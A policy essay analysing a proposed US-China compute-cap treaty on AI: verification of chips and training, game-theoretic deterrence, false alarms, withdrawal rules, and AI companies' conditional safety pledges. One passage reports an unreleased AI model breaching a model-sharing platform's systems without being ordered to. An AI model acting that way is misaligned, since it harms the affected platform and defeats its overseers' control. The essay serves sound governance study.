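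Supporters of acting first reply that some of the danger to a country comes from its own models. A cap on AI differs in this way from a ban on poison gas, since a gas shell in a depot rarely threatens its owner. How much restraint by one country alone would reduce the danger depends on whether either country's project could fail without the other's failing too.

Scher and colleagues write that many people put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that an American and a Chinese project each carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one project caused a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If the United States stopped its project, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. But if both projects relied on the same methods and would fail for the same reason, the chance would be 10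 per cent with or without the American project, and a unilateral stop would gain only time.

Researchers at MIRI lean towards the second picture because they think nobody knows how to control such systems. That is why the people most afraid of AI also insist that the halt must cover every country. Someone who thinks failures will come from careless companies and that careful ones can avoid them has more reason to favour unilateral restraint, unless the careless companies are in the rival country.

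Waiting also has a drawback, because a cap that depends on counting chips is easiest to enforce while few companies make them. Scher and colleagues warn that this advantage will fade. According to A News, Alibaba is already training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If the two governments spent five years waiting for each other, neither might then be able to check the other's promise.

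Weapons treaties give mixed evidence on whether a rival will follow the United States in giving up a weapon. Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention soon after the United States did, but the Soviet Union kept its germ weapons after the United States gave up its own. In both cases the American government thought it could do without the weapons, and it does not think that about advanced AI.

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of AI obligations that apply even if the United States and China have not joined. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies, whatever their own governments require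 or ratify.

The EU could act first partly because few of the most capable models come from Europe, so its rules put little of a lead at risk. The law also has gaps that would undermine a training cap. It exempts military uses and does not cover companies that never offer a model in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A rule tied to a market can improve how companies test and protect what they sell, but it cannot stop a government from building a dangerous system for itself.

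Leading states could still copy part of the approach. Testing before release, protecting models against theft and reporting accidents all benefit the country that requires them, even if its rival does nothing. Better protection against theft would also help a leading state keep its lead. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could start setting such requirements at home without waiting for a treaty.

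When a country acts alone, its next government can reverse the policy. Biden's 2023 reporting rule applied regardless of what China did, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A treaty would have been harder to leave, and other countries would have had a reason to object if the United States withdrew.

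## AI obligations that end if the United States or China breaks them

If the United States and China both accepted a limit on the computation used to train AI models, and one of them secretly trained a model that exceeded it, a compliance condition would release the other from the limit. France's condition for the poison gas ban was a single sentence that left France to judge the evidence and had no rule for restoring the ban. It is harder to specify for AI what triggers the release, what counts as evidence, who judges it, how far the release goes and how the limit is restored, mainly because a training run happens inside a building and leaves no casualties.

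### Which acts would count

A state could break the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues attach to their proposal by training a model above the cap of 10^24 FLOP, keeping more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site, diverting new chips from the tracked supply, or allowing banned research. Some of these breaches would be trivial. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, a university that failed to declare 20 chips would need about 19 months to reach the cap with them, while a secret site with 1,000 chips would need 12 days. If every breach released the other side from its obligations, the treaty would probably end within a year. It therefore needs a minimum size for breaches that release the other side, such as a hidden cluster that could reach the cap within a month, which would take about 400 chips.

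Private companies do most AI training, so the treaty also has to settle when a company's act counts as its government's. Under the draft, each party must prevent banned research by anyone in its jurisdiction and may not fund, host or supervise it elsewhere. The drafters wrote this to cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The wording covers that case, but it also makes a government answerable for projects it knew nothing about.

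AI systems can also do things that nobody ordered. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A treaty against AI cyberattacks could collapse over an accident like that if its release were as broad as France's. A better release would apply only if a government failed to stop a violation and open the site to inspectors within a fixed time after a complaint.

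An ally clause would do more damage in an AI treaty than in the gas ban, because a state cannot keep a training limit towards some countries and drop it towards others. A secret training run by a British company would therefore free China from its cap towards everyone.

### What inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues want this treaty, so the limits they concede are worth taking seriously. Some of the activities they would control are much easier to check than others:

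| Activity | How inspectors would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | Watch the few factories and suppliers involved | China is building its own supply chain |
| Holding chips | Compare declarations with sales records, power use and intelligence | Chips sold before the treaty may be hard to find |
| Training on declared chips | Stay on site, measure power and network traffic, rerun declared work | Inspectors need constant physical access |
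| Running existing models | Monitor what the models are doing | Nobody knows whether this can catch everything |
| Research on better methods | Interview researchers, track their jobs, protect informers | A few people with ordinary computers can hide |

The supply of chips is the strongest point. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could also make large-scale training difficult on declared chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than answering users' questions does, so a site with slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones.

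Remote monitoring would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think today's technology has security holes that a chip's owner could exploit. Until it improves, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to remain switched off. Under the draft, any hardware that inspectors cannot verify must be switched off, which puts the burden of proof on the owner.

Running existing models is a growing problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing AI systems were obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that it had. Once a permitted model can do such research, a government could break the treaty by running it on chips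 that inspectors have approved.

Better methods also make hidden sites more dangerous. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a result that takes 1,000 hidden chips today would take about 37 in three years. They would therefore ban research into better methods as well, although it is the hardest activity to check. They put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to interview, but admit that a small team working on a different approach could escape notice.

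### Who would judge

Under Article XI of the draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not resolve the complaint, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection under Article X. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until it does, foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

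On paper, all this could take less than two weeks. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so as the article stands, either could block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The drafters may have thought that neither country would accept less than a veto, but the veto weakens inspection in the two countries where it matters most.

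The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body learns. Each government would judge for itself whether the treaty had been broken, as France did, but would draw on shared data.

If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, demand that the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state must normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council before using force. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it must stop once inspectors confirm that the danger has ended. These limits resemble those on belligerent reprisals.

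The other parties would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and China and the United States both seem unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on their own territory.

Nowhere do these articles let the injured state resume training. The draft punishes the violator and leaves the cap in place for everyone else.

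### How long cheating can stay hidden

Would a threat to end the pact keep both sides honest? That depends on how quickly each would discover the other's cheating. Game theorists study the problem with a repeated game, in which the same players choose again every period, here every month. In each month a state gets one of three payoffs:

- T if it cheats unseen while the other complies;
- R if both comply;
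- P if both race openly.

T is the largest and P the smallest. The other side discovers the cheating after k months, and both sides then race permanently. The discount factor d is the weight a government gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It is lower if the government is impatient or expects the pact to end soon anyway.

A state that always complies collects R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats collects T for k months and P afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), or, rearranged:

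d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose each country gets a monthly payoff of 3 (R) while both comply, a cheater gets 5 (T) until it is caught, and both get 1 (P) after the pact ends. Suppose also that each country values next month's payoff at 0.9 (d) of the same payoff now. Complying is then better than cheating if d^k is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.5, where k is the number of months before cheating is detected. Since d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, the pact holds if cheating is detected within six months and fails if detection takes seven.

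These payoffs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to d. A government with d = 0.9 values a gain one year away at 28 per cent of the same gain today. With d = 0.98, the pact could survive a lag of 34 months. Leaders who think the next two years will decide the AI race are closer to d = 0.9, so slow inspection would not deter them from breaking the pact.

### False alarms

The test assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Now suppose that in any month there is a probability q that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, and that the pact then ends for good. The future of the pact is worth less to both sides, because it may end whatever they do. In the formula, d(1 − q) takes the place of d. With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, the results are:

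| Chance of a false alarm each month | Average life of the pact | Chance that it lasts five years | Longest lag at which complying still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 100% | 6 months |
| 1% | 100 months | 55% | 6 months |
| 2% | 50 months | 30% | 5 months |
| 5% | 20 months | 5% | 4 months |
| 10% | 10 months | Under 1% | 3 months |

False alarms do two kinds of harm. They end pacts that both sides were keeping, and they make cheating more attractive in the meantime.

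Acting on weaker evidence speeds up detection but produces more false alarms. Suppose one system catches cheating in three months with a 10 per cent monthly false-alarm rate, and another takes six months with a 1 per cent rate. Both pass the test, but the first pact would last ten months on average and the second more than eight years. This favours inspection before releasing either party from its obligations. An inspection that cleared up nine in ten false alarms would be worthwhile even if it added a month to the lag.

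Military and intelligence sites are the most likely source of false alarms. Some of these data centres exceed the 16-chip limit for reasons unrelated to AI, and the draft allows less intrusive checks there, so each power would have the least evidence about the sites it suspected most. Scher and colleagues' plan to reach the treaty in stages would help a little, because the two powers would begin by telling each other about large training runs in advance. They could learn what normal activity looks like before any promise depended on that knowledge.

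### When a lead cannot be won back

The test also assumes that detection takes away the cheater's advantage. After a gas attack, the victim can issue masks and retaliate with gas, which leaves the two armies roughly level again. But a state that has secretly trained a better model still has the model after its rival finds out.

If the cheater's monthly payoff after detection is W instead of P, complying is at least as good as cheating when d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − W). If the cheater keeps enough of its lead to get 2 a month instead of 1, the right side rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the pact holds only if the lag is three months or less. If the cheater gets 3 a month, the same as it got from complying, the right side is 1 and the pact fails however short the lag.

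Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so six months of secret work could nearly double the gap if the United States did it, or nearly close it if China did. The other country could recover if progress stayed steady, particularly if it could copy what the leader had found, but it might never recover if the secret work produced a model that could speed up AI research itself.

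If leads in AI do last, the threat to release the other side from its obligations has to come before training is complete. Inspectors who find a secret cluster before anyone switches it on have caught the violation before it harms the other side. A treaty that treats hidden chips as the violation is therefore much safer than one that requires proof of a training run.

### Would the injured state resume training?

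French gas shells would have landed on the enemy, but a state that resumes dangerous training also endangers its own population. If its project could fail independently of its rival's, resuming raises the total chance of catastrophe.

In the repeated game, let S = 0 be what a state gets by keeping its promise while the other races, and let P be what each gets when both race. With P = 1, the injured state does better by resuming than by standing still, so its threat to resume is credible. Now suppose both governments think an open race so dangerous that P falls to −1. If the cheater believes that its rival will resume, the threat deters it more strongly, and the longest tolerable lag rises from six months to ten. But the injured state would now do worse by carrying out the threat, getting −1 instead of 0. The cheater can work this out and may decide that it can race alone.

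Scher and colleagues think a race would probably end in disaster, so they have good reason not to offer a right to resume. But they concede that world leaders might have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Defenders of the threat can reply that it could work even if carrying it out would not be sensible. Nuclear deterrence has relied for decades on threats that would be ruinous to carry out. Governments also act out of fear and under pressure from voters, so a cheater could not count on restraint from a rival it had just deceived. A government that cheats also probably doubts that advanced AI is dangerous, and it may assume that its rival doubts it too. I think the threat would therefore have some force, but that is a poor reason to write it into a treaty. If deterrence failed, the treaty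 would have made the dangerous response look like the expected one.

The injured state could also respond without training anything. It could stop selling chips to the violator, stop renting it computing power or raise tariffs. China could restrict rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. A state that keeps cheating while its rival keeps the cap gets 5 a month, so sanctions would have to reduce that by 4 a month to match the effect of an open race. The injured state also needs something left to withhold. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and a restriction that applies whatever China does cannot punish a violation. It could deter cheating only if the United States eased it as part of the deal and could reimpose it.

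The French condition suits promises about the use of AI better. In the first stage of their plan, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, health care or elections. A state released from such a promise would harm its enemy rather than itself. But cyberattackers are hard to identify, and the laws of war would still protect hospitals after a release.

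### Notice periods and the way out

A state could also respond to cheating by leaving the treaty. Finke examined how comparable agreements end, including nuclear, naval, germ-weapon and climate treaties. They deal mainly with a state that wants to leave early, and none defines when the treaty has achieved its purpose and should lapse.

Finke judges possible exit rules by four standards. The rule should track the real level of risk, leave little doubt about whether its conditions have been met, preserve each state's freedom to decide, and have worked before. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events does well on the third standard but badly on the first two, because each state decides for itself what counts as extraordinary. He recommends a compute limit that runs for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax it. If the parties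 cannot agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw on four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the danger that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. The parties would need to be free of the agreement before that country could overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began would be free at about the time the site opened. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's data. Finke warns that it would be too long if construction became faster. Without the danger from such an outsider, he would not include a right to withdraw.

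That reasoning applies to an outsider that still has to build, but a party that cheats may already have the chips and the buildings. In the repeated game, the notice period adds to the time it takes to detect cheating. If the pact can survive a total delay of six months, four months of notice leaves two for detection. With the twelve months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, d^12 is 0.28 and the test fails even if detection is immediate. A treaty that relies on release from its obligations to deter cheating therefore needs a fast right to suspend after a confirmed breach, separate from a slower right to leave for other reasons.

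Scher and colleagues do not rely on releasing states from their obligations, and Article XV of their draft makes leaving very unattractive. A departing state must use the year to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards it remains exposed to Protective Actions. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. These terms would prevent a state from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving. But the United States could also leave only by giving up the hardware that was its reason for leaving, which the Senate would be unlikely to accept.

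Another option they mention is for American and Chinese officials to install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chip clusters. If one country cheated, the other could then stop it without training anything itself. But a false alarm could lead to the destruction of hardware worth billions of dollars, and the switches would not reach hidden chips.

### Promises that AI companies have already made

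Two American developers have published safety promises that depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's original policy of 2023 committed it to halt development and deployment if its tests showed that a model could cross certain risk thresholds, as City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* recounts. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains three promises tied to competitors:

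- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
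- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" refers roughly to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The promises to delay do not cover weaker models. They also do not apply when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. In the policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

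Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. A treaty that required a state to stop development based on its own tests would create the same incentive.

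City AM called the change the start of a "scary slippery slope". People also disagreed about what Anthropic had given up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the people who pushed for the rewrite argued that the old text had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a promise to delay "if needed" could hardly have meant "unless others are not delaying". France avoided that kind of dispute in 1926 by stating its conditions when it joined the Geneva Protocol.

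OpenAI's condition is closer to the French one, because a rival's act triggers it. When it announced its updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership decides on safeguards and a board committee oversees the decisions.

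Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. One objection is that the company deciding whether a rival has been careless enough to justify looser rules has a commercial interest in releasing its own model. If a third company promises nothing, every company with such a clause could also lower its safeguards to just above that company's level. The clause does limit the adjustment and require OpenAI to announce it, which is more than France promised, but it has no rule for restoring the old safeguards if the rival improves. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing severe risks, but Free Press Journal reported that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

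OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves when they are released from their commitments, and each can change the terms. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. A treaty could keep OpenAI's requirements that an adjustment be limited and publicly announced, but have someone other than the party seeking release decide whether it is justified.

### Full, graduated or no release

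| Design | After a confirmed violation | After a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The other state is free of the whole treaty | The pact ends by mistake | Both states may race towards systems they fear |
| Graduated release | The other state may respond in steps, each with an end date | Both lose a few months | A fast cheat may outrun the steps |
| No release | Everyone stays bound, and the council punishes the violator | An innocent state may face sanctions | The injured state may leave or cheat in turn |

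Full release is the simplest threat and, on the repeated-game test, the strongest. It makes sense for a government that fears its rival's lead much more than it fears the technology, but it is a bad choice for two governments that accepted the cap because they thought unlimited training was dangerous. A single mistake would allow unlimited training again.

If a violation does not release the other parties from their obligations, a false accusation cannot end the cap. This design suits violations by small states, which the United States and China could punish together. If one of those two is accused, enforcement depends on an Executive Council in which the accused has a seat, and a government that was falling behind would probably not stay bound for long.

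Graduated release weakens deterrence somewhat. Suppose that in the repeated game a violation leads to a few months of open racing, after which both sides comply again. With the earlier payoffs, the cheater gains 2 a month while hidden and loses 2 a month during the suspension. If it is caught after three months, a five-month suspension is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If it is caught after six months, the suspension has to last 21 months. Short penalties therefore work only if detection is fast, but they make mistakes much less harmful. With a 2 per cent monthly chance of a false alarm and a five-month suspension, the two countries would spend about one month in eleven outside the cap instead of losing it for good.

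Several months of open racing would still produce models that nobody can reliably take back, since a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Responses to a violation should therefore begin with measures that are easy to reverse. If an accused state refused an inspection, or inspectors confirmed a violation, the other state could suspend chip sales and shared access to computing. It would raise its own cap only if the violation continued, and only to the size of its rival's training run, much as the naval powers did with their escalator clause. Inspectors would stay at declared sites throughout, and safety tests and protection against theft would continue, because both states need those whatever the other does. Each response would lapse after a fixed period unless the injured state produced new evidence, which would give the accused state a reason to allow inspections.

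The steps would take months, so they would fail against a rival whose secret model gave it a lasting lead within weeks. Releasing the injured state from all its obligations would also fail, because that state would start its own training from behind. Finding hidden chips early protects a state from this danger better than any right to respond.
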